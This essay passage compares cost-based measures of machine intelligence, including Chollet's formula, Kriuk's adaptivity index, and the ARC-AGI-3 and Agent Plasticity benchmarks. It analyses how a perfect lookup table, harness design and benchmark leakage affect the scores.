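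In the three-input world, a complete table for all eight named tasks has 24 one-bit entries, while the yes-guesser needs 3 bits to remember the answers it sees. Suppose the evaluator ignores program length and adds a charge of $p$ per bit to the total error cost. On the key yes, no, yes, the table then has a total cost of $24p$ and the yes-guesser has a total cost of $2/3+3p$. Any charge above zero removes the table's perfect score, but the table still comes first if $p$ is below $2/63$, or about 0.03. If the task set contains only this key, the table needs three entries, and its total cost of $3p$ is lower than the yes-guesser's for every $p$.

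A high enough storage charge can therefore keep a table from ranking first when its answers take up more space than a rule for working them out. When they take up less space, the table ranks first, and arguably it should. A shopkeeper who sells nine items at fixed prices does better to remember the prices than to work them out for every customer, but nobody would take that as a sign of great intelligence.

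## Measures that charge for prior knowledge and practice

A storage charge depends on how much a system holds, whether or not any of it helps with the task. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed charging only for relevant information. The formula in *On the Measure of Intelligence* gives a system less credit the more information about the task it used, whether it had that information at the start or learned it in practice.

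Chollet begins by separating skill from intelligence. People often infer intelligence from skill because, for example, anyone who plays chess well must have learned it, and a person who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. This inference fails for machines, because a developer can give a machine any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. A strong chess program is then evidence of its programmers' intelligence, much as Block said of his machine's puns. Chollet concludes that skill at a task can demonstrate intelligence only if the task is to learn a wide range of new tasks.

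### The formula

The formula treats the learner and the program it produces as two separate things. The learner, which Chollet calls the intelligent system, trains on a task by answering questions and getting feedback. It then hands over a fixed program, and the evaluator grades that program on new questions. In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of system $IS$ is

$$I_{IS}=\underset{T\in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}P_C\,\frac{GD_{IS,T,C}}{P_{IS,T}+E_{IS,T,C}}\right]$$

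The scope is the set of tasks in the average. For each task $T$, the evaluator chooses the level of skill $\theta_T$ that counts as solving it and the value $\omega_T$ of solving it. A curriculum $C$ is one possible course of training, and $P_C$ is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system to the required skill level, so a system that reaches it nine times out of ten typically loses about a tenth of its score.

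The fraction divides generalization difficulty ($GD$) by prior knowledge ($P_{IS,T}$) plus experience ($E$). All three are relative to the Kolmogorov complexity of $S$, the shortest program that solves the task. Write $K(S\mid x)$ for the length of the shortest program that produces $S$ when it can use $x$, and $IS_0$ for the system before training. Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the initial system already contains:

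$$P_{IS,T}=\frac{K(S)-K(S\mid IS_0)}{K(S)}$$

Irrelevant knowledge costs almost nothing, so a huge system may score as well as a small one.

Experience is the relevant information that each training step adds to what the system already holds, summed over all the steps and divided by $K(S)$. If a fast learner absorbs everything it needs in 10 steps of a 100-step curriculum, the other 90 add nothing to its experience. For a slow learner that needs all 100 steps, they all count, so its experience can be greater than 1.

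Generalization difficulty compares the solution with $R$, the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training:

$$GD_{T,C}=\frac{K(S\mid R)}{K(S)}$$

If $R$ also solves the test questions, the difficulty is zero. In one of Chollet's examples, a learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The very short rule "true if above zero" fits both but fails on the next case, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the answer of the nearer one gets it right, because it keeps details that the short rule discards.

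Chollet describes the difficulty as the share of the solution that $R$ explains, but the formula gives the share that $R$ leaves unexplained. The rest of the discussion agrees with the formula, so the description is a slip.

This plain version of the difficulty ignores what the system knew beforehand. Chollet therefore adds a "developer-aware" version, which also takes the initial system into account:

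$$GD_{IS,T,C}=\frac{K(S\mid R,\,IS_0)}{K(S)}$$

The intelligence formula uses the developer-aware version.

### The perfect table's score

In Chollet's terms, a lookup table is a finished program, not a learner. To score it, we can imagine a system that has the table from the start and outputs it whatever happens in training. Suppose the shortest solution to the task is 1,000 bits long and $\omega_T\theta_T=1$.

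We can compare the table with an invented learner that starts with 200 bits of the solution and gets the other 800 in training. The shortest program that fits the training keeps 500 of those 800 bits and discards 300. Ignoring a few bits of overhead, the scores are:

| Term | Learner | Perfect table |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | 0.2 | 1 |
| Experience | 0.8 | 0 |
| Plain generalization difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
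| Developer-aware generalization difficulty | 0.3 | 0 |
| Score with the plain version | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score with the developer-aware version | 0.3 | 0 |

The table scores zero under the developer-aware version because its built-in answers require no generalization. Chollet likewise says that any system that can do well on a task from the start "would score poorly".

In the plain version, the table and the learner get the same score. No deterministic system that ends up with the shortest solution can score higher than the table on the same curriculum, because every bit of the solution must be present at the start or acquired in training, so prior knowledge and experience add up to at least 1. If the learner fails in one training run out of ten, its score drops to 0.45 and the table scores higher. The penalty on a perfect table therefore comes entirely from including the initial system in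 the numerator, not from dividing by prior knowledge.

As with the fall in errors per example, a table with the wrong response in every entry also scores zero, here because it never reaches the required skill. Chollet wouldn't see this as a fault, since the formula isn't supposed to measure skill. But it means the choice of test matters, because a chess grandmaster would score close to zero on chess. Chollet recommends tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, and the ARC-AGI benchmarks use such tasks.

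### Widening the scope to every task

The evaluator, not the formula, decides which tasks belong in the scope and how much they are worth. Chollet calls these values the definition's subjective frame of reference. An evaluator of human-like intelligence, for example, would give high values to tasks that matter to people and no value to the rest. Chollet makes this choice explicit, but Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that most definitions of artificial general intelligence leave such choices implicit, even though the choices largely determine the verdict.

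An average over every expressible task needs unequal weights. *On the independence between phenomenal consciousness and computational intelligence* (2022) argues that any entity would score about zero on such a measure because it would fail at infinitely many problems, but this follows only if the tasks it can learn have almost no combined weight. If a system gets a positive score on a task with half the total weight, that score adds the same amount to the average however many other tasks the system fails. As with Legg and Hutter's measure, the average depends mostly on which tasks get substantial weights.

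With a finite set of tasks, the weights can be equal, but then the perfect table may no longer score zero. Suppose each answer key has 1,000 yes-or-no answers decided by coin tosses, so that nearly all keys have a complexity of about 1,000 bits. A table of eight such keys contains all the answers, but specifying which key the evaluator will use takes another 3 bits. Suppose the evaluator names the key during training and asks no graded questions then. The table has prior knowledge of 0.997, and the name adds experience of 0.003. The shortest program that fits the training doesn't use the name, because no graded answer in training depends on it. The developer-aware difficulty is therefore 0.003, and so is the score.

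A table that covers more keys needs longer names. With $2^{500}$ keys, each name takes 500 bits and the table scores 0.5. With all $2^{1000}$ keys, it scores 1, the most that any deterministic system with the shortest solution can score. By Chollet's definition, this table has practically no prior knowledge of a typical key, because a few lines of code could print every possible key without indicating which one is correct. The name supplies the whole answer, as it did in the three-input world.

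If the evaluator hides the name and reveals answers instead, every deterministic learner scores about zero. When training reveals all the answers, the shortest program that fits the training data already solves the task. When some answers stay hidden, the learner gets them right only if its built-in guesses happen to match the answer key, and the developer-aware version of the measure counts those guesses as prior knowledge.

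Chollet would expect this, because he takes the no-free-lunch theorems to mean that learning from data requires assumptions about it. People seem to be born with some of these assumptions, including that the world contains lasting objects and that some of these objects have goals. Chollet therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all intelligence and argues that, for now, we can meaningfully assess intelligence only on tasks relevant to humans. This restriction is reasonable, but it means his formula was not intended to cover every expressible task.

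### Quantities that nobody can compute

Every term in the fraction depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which depends on the choice of reference language. Changing the language changes a complexity by at most a constant, but Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that a constant can greatly change a ratio. If the two complexities in the generalization difficulty are 1 and 100 bits, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language that makes every program a million bits longer, they are 1,000,001 and 1,000,100 bits, and the difficulty is almost 1.

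This can also change which system scores higher. In the longer language, the perfect table's score rises from 0 to 1,000, and the invented learner's from 0.3 to 1,000.3. A slower learner that has to receive its 800 bits twice scores 0.17 in the original language, above the table's 0, but only about 556 in the longer one, far below the table's 1,000.

Gurevich accepts that an evaluator could, in principle, avoid this by choosing one language with little built into it. But even then, no program can compute the complexities or estimate all of them to within a fixed margin. If a program could always get within $N$ bits, subtracting $N$ from its estimates would give a computable lower bound that grows as complexity grows, and a theorem rules out any such bound. Choi cites Gregory Chaitin's related result that no formal system can prove that an object's complexity is above a certain level. Anyone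 who finds a short solution knows that the complexity is at most that solution's length, but may never be able to prove that there isn't a much shorter one.

Choi can sometimes avoid this problem. If a program of fixed size produces ever longer outputs, the data that distinguish typical outputs must also grow, which is enough to prove that Choi's ratio grows without limit. Chollet's formula requires actual values for particular tasks, which this argument doesn't provide.

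Gurevich thinks the formalism isn't important to Chollet's approach and works better as motivation and inspiration. Chollet's practical advice supports this reading. Because fully quantifying prior knowledge is impractical, *On the Measure of Intelligence* recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, choosing a skill level they can all reach, and ranking highest the one that needs the least experience to reach it. This is formula (b), the cost to reach a standard, restricted to systems with similar prior knowledge. A perfect table would win if the evaluator included it in the comparison, because it needs no experience.

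### Bennett's objection

Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, criticizes AIXI as both incomputable and subjective. Bennett agrees with Chollet that intelligence is the ability to generalize, but Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* relies on the same incomputable quantity as AIXI. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) extends the charge of subjectivity to Chollet. It argues that Chollet, like Legg and Hutter, treats intelligence as a property of software that acts on the world through an interpreter. The same software can do well with one interpreter and badly with another, so its performance isn't a property of the software alone.

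Bennett's alternative describes tasks in a finite vocabulary of facts about the world, without an interpreter. The learner chooses the "weakest" rule that fits the examples, meaning the one that allows the most possible decisions. In a small experiment with binary addition, Bennett gave a program some of the 16 possible sums and checked whether its rule produced all of them. With 14 examples, the weakest rule succeeded in 68 percent of trials and the shortest rule in 24 percent. With six examples, the rates were 11 and 10 percent.

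This makes the measure computable, although the search can grow exponentially with the size of the vocabulary. It does less to remove subjectivity, because somebody has to choose the vocabulary, and Bennett acknowledges that this choice limits which tasks and rules can exist. The proof that weak rules generalize best also gives every task in the chosen language equal weight.

Bennett agrees with Chollet that a lookup table with enough memory and advance knowledge can mimic any skill, but fails as soon as we add an environment it doesn't cover. If a table already holds every correct decision, intelligence is useless, and Bennett's formula for the usefulness of intelligence gives zero. Adding an environment is a good test for any real table, but it doesn't work on an imaginary table that covers every expressible task, because there is nothing left to add.

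### Is learning efficiency what people mean by intelligence?

Chen accepts that efficient learning can be tested but doubts that it matches the ordinary meaning of "intelligence". Chen points out that children learn better than adults, and that some AI systems can memorize hundreds of thousands of data points in a short time. A measure of learning efficiency would rank these systems far above people, which contradicts the common view that AI in general isn't far more intelligent than people. Chen also argues that "learning" means different things for AI systems and people, since most AI systems learn in a separate training phase while people learn continuously from their surroundings.

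The memorization example is a weak objection to Chollet's formula, which leaves out speed and gives no credit for tasks that memorized answers can solve. Chen also criticizes the definition for relying on a strong premise, unlimited data and computing power. This misreads Chollet, who warns against unlimited data and counts the relevant information a system uses. The formula also doesn't need a constant rate of learning, the other premise Chen attributes to it, because it is based on the total experience a learner uses to reach a fixed level of skill.

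The objection about children is harder to answer. An adult who knows twenty card games may learn the next one faster than a child and still get a lower score, because the formula counts her relevant knowledge of the other twenty as prior knowledge. This makes sense for a measure of how efficiently someone uses information, but it is strange if "intelligence" has its everyday meaning.

### Artificial Adaptive Intelligence

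Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, charges for another kind of help, the work that people do to adapt a system to each task. This work includes choosing hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that a person picks and the system doesn't work out from the data. Kriuk sees adaptive intelligence as a stage between narrow and general AI. It is a matter of degree, and a system has it for a given task distribution to the extent that it meets three clauses:

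1. It performs competitively on every task with a system that specializes in that task.
2. The hyperparameters that people choose for it don't depend on the task.
3. It reconfigures its own parameters, structure or learning process according to properties of the task that it has inferred itself.

Kriuk notes that a very large fixed system could meet the first two clauses by absorbing the whole task distribution during training. A perfect lookup table would meet them too. The third clause is meant to exclude such systems by requiring a system to change itself when it encounters a new task.

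Kriuk accepts any mechanism that makes behaviour depend on properties the system has inferred, including learning from examples in a prompt, which leaves a model's stored parameters unchanged. This requirement excludes a table that gives the same response to an input whatever came before. It may not exclude a table like Block's, which has an entry for every possible history, so that its responses depend on the examples it has been given. A system could also store a finished solution for each task, use the first few questions to identify the task and then switch to the right solution. It is hard to see why that wouldn't count. Kriuk could say that retrieval isn't inference, but would then have to explain what kind of processing is, a question Block couldn't answer about his own machine.

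Kriuk's numerical score doesn't include the third clause at all. The adaptivity index is defined as

$$\alpha=\left(1-\frac{h}{h_{\max}}\right)\rho$$

where $h$ is the expected number of hyperparameters that people have to set per task, $h_{\max}$ is the number for a fully hand-tuned specialist, and $\rho$ is the system's performance relative to that specialist, from 0 to 1. A learner that needs 5 settings instead of 50 and performs 95 percent as well scores $0.9\times0.95=0.855$. A perfect table needs no settings and performs at least as well as the specialist, so it scores 1, the maximum. Kriuk calls the index crude and admits that developers can game the count by moving their choices into training, which is much what the team that fills in a lookup table does.

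## Two benchmarks that score efficiency and improvement

Nobody can test a system on every expressible task, so people who measure real systems choose some tasks and keep some of those secret. Two benchmarks from 2026 do this but measure efficiency differently. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes to win games it hasn't seen before, while Agent Plasticity measures how much a system's play improves per dollar spent on learning.

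### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of 135 small video games, called environments. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released the benchmark in March. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The game waits for every move, so quick reflexes don't help.

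The games rely only on knowledge that the designers think everyone has, for example that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. This applies Chollet's advice to compare systems with similar prior knowledge. The games leave out most of what people do with their intelligence, including anything that involves language, numbers or cultural conventions, and anything that takes much longer than 20 minutes.

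The designers also wanted the games to differ from one another. They rejected a pair as too similar if one program could solve both games and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. This test is lenient because, when the two solutions are equally long, a pair is rejected only if the joint program is no longer than either of them.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models through their makers' servers, and keeps the last 55 for a competition.

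### The scoring and its revision

If a human needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the system needs $a$, the system's score for the level is

$$S=\left[\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right]^2$$

If a human takes 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25 percent and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. Without squaring the ratio, 20 actions would score 50 percent, which the designers thought too generous. The score measures the cost to reach a standard, counted in actions and compared with a human's.

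The formula comes from the April revision of the paper. At release, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, no level could score above 100 percent, and the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. The revision uses an easier baseline, the upper median of the players who finished the level (the third-best of five, for example). If the second-best player needed 10 actions and the upper-median player needed 15, a system that takes 30 now scores 25 percent instead of 11.

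The new cap also gives a system some credit for beating the human. *ARC-AGI-3* states a maximum of 115 percent per level, but the formula squares the ratio after capping it, so the maximum is about 132 percent. This can't push the total above 100 percent, because a second cap limits each game's score to the weighted share of levels completed. In a game with five levels, the fifth counts five times as much as the first, and a system that finishes only the first four can't score above 10/15, or 67 percent.

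To save money, the foundation stops a system on the official leaderboard after five times the human median number of actions. The system in the example, which needs 100 actions where a person needs 10, would therefore score nothing. The lowest score for a finished level is about 4 percent.

Only moves in the game count as actions. A system can reason for any length of time and use any tools it has without lowering its score. The designers chose this unit because people and machines both take actions, whereas nobody has a good way to compare a minute of human thought with a minute of computation. They add that a system that takes fewer actions also uses less data and runs fewer risks.

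This is a reasonable way to penalize blind trial and error in the game, but it doesn't penalize blind trial and error done internally. Once a system has worked out the rules, it can check a million possible continuations before making a move, and only the move counts toward its score. Newell and Simon thought that intelligence should avert this kind of exponential search.

A score of 100 percent is also higher than a typical person gets. The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it if at least two of them finished every level, which is all it means by saying that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

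### A lookup table of 110 kilobytes

The foundation has published a program that scores 100 percent on all 25 public games by replaying recorded human moves. It is a lookup table, but a tiny one, unlike Block's. A player has 4,102 possible actions (six keys, counting undo, and 4,096 cells), so storing each action takes 13 bits. If each game took 500 actions, the winning moves for all 135 games would fit into about 110 kilobytes.

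The recorded moves are nearly useless on an unfamiliar game, because moves that win one game are little better than random in another. The designers wanted random play to win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, apart from some easy opening levels. But a table that included the winning moves for the private games would score 100 percent on those too, because the games are deterministic and the opening picture would almost certainly identify each one.

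So only secrecy protects the score from such a table. In its testing policy, ARC Prize requires companies to keep no data from the tests, but acknowledges that some of the semi-private games may leak over time.

One comparison in the paper is weaker evidence of a difference between known and unknown games than it looks. Researchers at Duke University built a harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. With this harness, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a variant of a game called TR87 and 0 percent on another called BP35. Without it, the model scored 0 percent on both.

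According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the researchers built their harnesses for three public games other than TR87 and BP35 and had no access to the rest at the time, so both games were new to them. The Decoder, however, described TR87 as a known environment and BP35 as an unfamiliar one. The result shows that a strategy can work on one new game and fail on the next, but the replay program is much better evidence about stored answers.

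A developer can also prepare a model for the type of game without storing any moves. The foundation thinks this happened, perhaps by accident, with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles on coloured grids. In testing, Google's Gemini 3 received the colours only as numbers, without the benchmark's name, yet in its reasoning it correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta.

Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in July. ARC Prize credits the model's stronger logical reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed it after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. Its gain over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than the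 older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on the genre, though it can't show what data Anthropic used.

### From under 1 percent to 99.9 percent

At release, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37 percent. In the April revision, Opus 4.6 led with 0.50 percent. Later in the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto reports 1.5 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 7.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Later the same month, Opus 5 nearly quadrupled GPT-5.6 Sol's record.

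On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still gave the same figures on 28 October.

The Standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's own provider designed. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses a long history into a summary. The headline figures also come from different levels of reasoning effort, so it is fairer to compare along the rows:

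| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Dollars, Standard | Dollars, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26,098 | 17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37,317 | 18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40,705 | 18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48,090 | 19,285 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper because Astra finished the games in fewer moves and so needed fewer model calls. Penalizing computation instead of actions would therefore have ranked these four settings in nearly the same order.

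Counting cost would make a large difference to the comparison with people, and the result would depend on how human work is priced. Astra's run at max effort with the Standard harness cost about 475 dollars per game. ARC Prize estimates that a human tester's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent of electricity per game, but the foundation paid its testers at least 115 dollars for a session of about nine games, or about 13 dollars per game.

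### Where the measured system ends

OpenAI had raised the problem of the harness in July. Its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead of cutting it, the same model scored 38.3 percent and produced about a sixth as much text.

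The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3 percent with Opus 5's 30.2 percent. The two scores aren't comparable, because OpenAI used the public games and Opus 5's official score comes from the semi-private ones. It also isn't clear which set is harder. The foundation's paper describes the private games as significantly more difficult, while its testing policy says the public ones are harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's official scores, 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the semi-private ones, fit the paper's description better.

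The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly attributes the gap between Astra's scores to the harness. But the harness alone doesn't produce a score of 99.9 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same memory features in July and scored 38.3 percent, though on the public games.

Both Astra scores are correct, but they measure two different systems. Memory helps a learner improve, as it did in the three-input world. A harness that discards a model's reasoning makes the model a worse learner, even though its weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same.

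Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. This distinction is sensible because a general memory helps with any long task, while advice about these particular games is prior knowledge that the developers supplied. He admits that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but finds this acceptable if the testers report the settings and the cost.

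The Standard harness isn't neutral either, because it favors models that are good at writing notes to themselves and handicaps models trained to rely on hidden reasoning. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The Provider Adapter score is more useful for judging what a customer can get from Astra, while the Standard score is better for comparing models under the same conditions.

### Measuring improvement per dollar

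ARC-AGI-3 measures learning indirectly, by how few actions a system needs in a new game. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) measures improvement directly. The model's weights stay fixed, but it builds up a folder of files, which can contain programs, strategies and notes. It starts every game with no memory except this folder. After a round of training games, it reviews what happened and revises the files.

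The main chess experiment has 20 rounds of revision, each with 16 training games against Stockfish, a strong chess program that the experimenters weakened to various levels. A separate, full-strength Stockfish grades every move the model makes in training. The experimenters then test each version of the folder in 12 held-out games at similar difficulty and 12 against a stronger opponent. The model cannot review these games or their scores. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2, and the total is scaled so that winning every game scores 100.

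If $S_0$ is the held-out score at the start, $S_T$ the score after $T$ rounds and $C_T$ the money spent on learning, the average plasticity is

$$P=\frac{S_T-S_0}{C_T}$$

This measures how much the score rises per dollar, rather than how much errors fall per example. The spending covers the training games and the reviews, including revisions that the experimenters' automatic checks reject, but not the held-out games.

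The average drops if an agent stops improving but keeps spending. An agent that gains 40 points for 200 dollars has a plasticity of 200 points per thousand dollars. If it then spends another 200 dollars without improving, its plasticity falls to 100. Singh and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve to the scores and stop counting when the curve reaches 90 percent of its total rise. If the agent has gained less than 10 points by then, they set its plasticity to zero.

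They tested eight models on chess and some of them also on Go (5 × 5 board) and Hex (6 × 6 board). The plasticity figures below combine all three games.

| Model | Held-out chess score at start | Average over last five rounds | Plasticity, points per 1,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | near 0 | 36.9 | 298 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0 | 66.4 | 233 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 37.5 | 73.3 | 57 |

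Fable 5 becomes the best chess player but has less than a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's plasticity. The two gain about the same number of points in chess, so most of the difference probably comes from what they spend. The ranking therefore depends on what companies charge. If Anthropic cut Fable 5's price by 81 percent, Fable 5 would overtake Sol without learning any faster. Singh and colleagues use dollars as the closest available proxy for computation and acknowledge that plasticity depends on prices and on how much room an agent has to improve.

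### What the agents stored

A perfect table gets the top score on ARC-AGI-3 but zero on this benchmark, because its score can't rise.

A table that starts empty can earn some plasticity, and one agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, built a small one. After losing a training game in which it made a bad queen move on its third turn, it added that position and move to a list of moves to avoid. Two rounds later, the same position came up in a held-out game, and it played a better move. The improvement depended on that entry, because the agent's program chose the bad move again when Singh and colleagues deleted the entry.

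Every chess game starts from the same position, so early positions often recur and stored answers for them carry over to held-out games. Later positions rarely recur, so stored answers rarely help there. A growing table of stored answers should do much better on training games it has seen repeatedly than on held-out ones, which is a good reason to report both scores.

Stored answers can also do harm. GPT-5.5 learned from its losses not to capture a certain pawn early with its knight, and it repeatedly wrote this rule into its notes and program. But it also kept a list of prepared opening moves, which its program checked before the rules. In the last round it played the forbidden capture from the list and lost the game.

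Most of the strongest agents' files weren't tables, though. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote their own chess programs, which search ahead for good moves, and Fable 5 improved its program after particular mistakes, for example by giving it more time in endgames. These programs do generalize to new positions, but that may owe less to the training games than the benchmark's name suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its program in the first revision and almost certainly knew how such programs work from its original training. Unlike Chollet's formula, plasticity doesn't lower an agent's score for that prior knowledge.

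Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the value of experience from the value of extra computing time. To separate them, they would have to give an agent the same budget for revising its files but no feedback from games. If the agent improved as much without feedback, the measure would mainly be tracking how efficiently a model can write a chess program.

The results are also noisy, because each round has 12 held-out games and one extra win adds more than 8 points. Averaging over five rounds reduces the noise, but small differences in plasticity still mean little.

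The choice of games has an even larger effect. All of them are well known and have clear rules and a score, whereas ARC-AGI-3 uses new games by design. The held-out games test whether practising chess helps an agent win more games of chess, but not whether it helps with anything else. In NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game, Claude Opus 5.5 roughly tripled its average score, from about 2,000 points to about 6,000. The average for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most plastic model on the board games, fell from about 570 to 420. An evaluator who counted only NetHack would find no reliable improvement in GPT-5.6 Sol.

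## When a cost-based measure stops applying

A perfect lookup table gets the highest possible score on some cost-based measures and zero on others.

| Measure | Tasks covered | Weights | Cost charged | Score of a perfect table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's rate of improvement | Everything the system can solve | Those of the overall score | Time | 0 |
| Legg and Hutter | All computable environments | $2^{-K}$, so simple ones count most | Lost reward | Close to the maximum, if the table is finite but large enough |
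| Yudkowsky's optimization per resource | Many domains | Not specified | Resources used | Low, if storage counts as a resource |
| Choi | One domain at a time | Every independent output counts equally | Length of program and stored data | Tends to 0 as the table grows |
| Smith | Problems that a computer can generate and check quickly | None, because the better system must do at least as well on every test | Lost points, ignoring any finite delay | Unbeatable on a puzzle of fixed size |
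| Chollet | Tasks the evaluator picks | The evaluator's values | Relevant prior knowledge and experience | 0 on a single task |
| Kriuk's adaptivity index | A stated task distribution | Those of the distribution | Settings that people choose for each task | 1, the maximum |
| *ARC-AGI-3* | 135 games | Equal for each game, higher for later levels | Actions in the game | 100 percent |
| Agent Plasticity | Mainly chess, Go and Hex | Set by the choice of games | Dollars spent on learning | 0 |

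The perfect lookup table scores well on measures of performance that ignore storage, but badly on measures that reward improvement or penalize the information a system already stores. On Choi's measure, a table of every possible 100-word conversation scores about $10^{-400}$.

Any of these measures can also fail to give a meaningful answer. Some failures can happen with a single task, while others arise because the tasks include everything.

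### No errors left to remove

A rate of improvement is of little use for judging a system that has nothing left to improve. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) proposes dividing the useful information a system gains by the energy it dissipates while learning. On this measure, a trained system that has stopped learning scores zero, which Djordjevic interprets as "zero current acquisition efficiency, not zero intelligence". An evaluator can spot the problem by checking whether the cost started at zero or the score is already at its maximum.

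Performance scores also stop being informative at the top. According to *Schema* (2026), the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games have 183 levels. An agent scores 100 percent whether it matches the human number of actions on every level or needs only half as many. *VISTA* (2026) therefore also reports total actions to distinguish runs with the same score. Its version of the scoring formula caps each level's score at 115 percent after squaring, so the 132 percent cap implied by the formula in *ARC-AGI-3* is probably a mistake.

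The usual way to repair a measure is to add harder tasks, but the new scores then can't be compared with the old ones. A system that scored 99 percent on the old tasks and 40 percent on the new ones hasn't become worse. If the measure already includes every task that can be expressed, there are no harder tasks to add.

### Resources that cost nothing

Suppose two programs must factor 8,051. One divides by 2, 3, 4 and so on, and succeeds on the 82nd attempt, with 83. The other looks for a difference of two squares and succeeds on the first, because $8{,}051=90^2-7^2=(90-7)(90+7)$. Both answers are correct, so the programs score the same if computing time doesn't count against them.

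An evaluator can test how much a ranking depends on scarcity by leaving each resource out of the score in turn. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that ARC-AGI-3 already does this for thinking. If computing steps are free, the two factoring programs tie. Counting the steps anyway would separate them, but it would penalize something that doesn't matter to the user. Wang would accept the tie, because on his definition a system that has all the resources it needs has no use for intelligence.

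Another problem is that a measure that divides by the resource grows without bound as the resource approaches zero. Djordjevic acknowledges this for energy and relies on Landauer's limit to keep the ratio finite. This limit is the minimum energy a physical system must dissipate to erase one bit of information, about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. It works for real learners, which erase bits, but not for a definition that covers every conceivable system, because it sets no minimum for a computation that erases nothing.

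### Steps or orders of magnitude

If practice cuts system A's time on a task from 1,000 steps to 500, and system B's from 10 to 1, A saves 500 steps and B saves 9, so A improves more. On a logarithmic scale that counts halvings, A improves by 1 and B by about 3.3, so B improves more. An evaluator can test whether a ranking depends on the scale by converting the costs to logarithms or squares and checking whether the order changes.

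B is faster than A before and after practice on any scale, but with several tasks the scale can also change which system performs better on average. ARC-AGI-3 squares the ratio of human actions to the system's actions. Suppose there are two games with one level each. A steady system needs 1.5 times the human number of actions in both, while an uneven one matches the human in one game and needs four times as many actions in the other. With squaring, the steady system scores 44 percent and the uneven one 53 percent. Without squaring, they score 67 and 63 percent. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* describes the square as a penalty on unguided exploration, but squaring can also favour uneven systems.

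The best fix is to choose the scale before the test, for a reason that doesn't depend on the results. Someone who pays by the step should count steps, and someone who compares methods across problems of very different sizes may prefer logarithms. Either way, the evaluator gives up the claim that "improvement" has one meaning. Logarithms also fail at zero, since going from one error to none counts as an infinite improvement. A more cautious evaluator could report only which system has the lower cost on each task at each stage. Changing the scale doesn't affect that comparison, but the comparison doesn't give a rate of improvement.

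### Work done outside the system

Even when the times are undisputed, a cost-based score depends on whose work the evaluator counts. If a tutor spends an hour working out solutions and a student copies them in five minutes, the evaluator could count the student's 5 minutes or the pair's 65. If 100 students copy the same solutions and the evaluator divides the tutor's hour equally among them, each student's total is 5.6 minutes.

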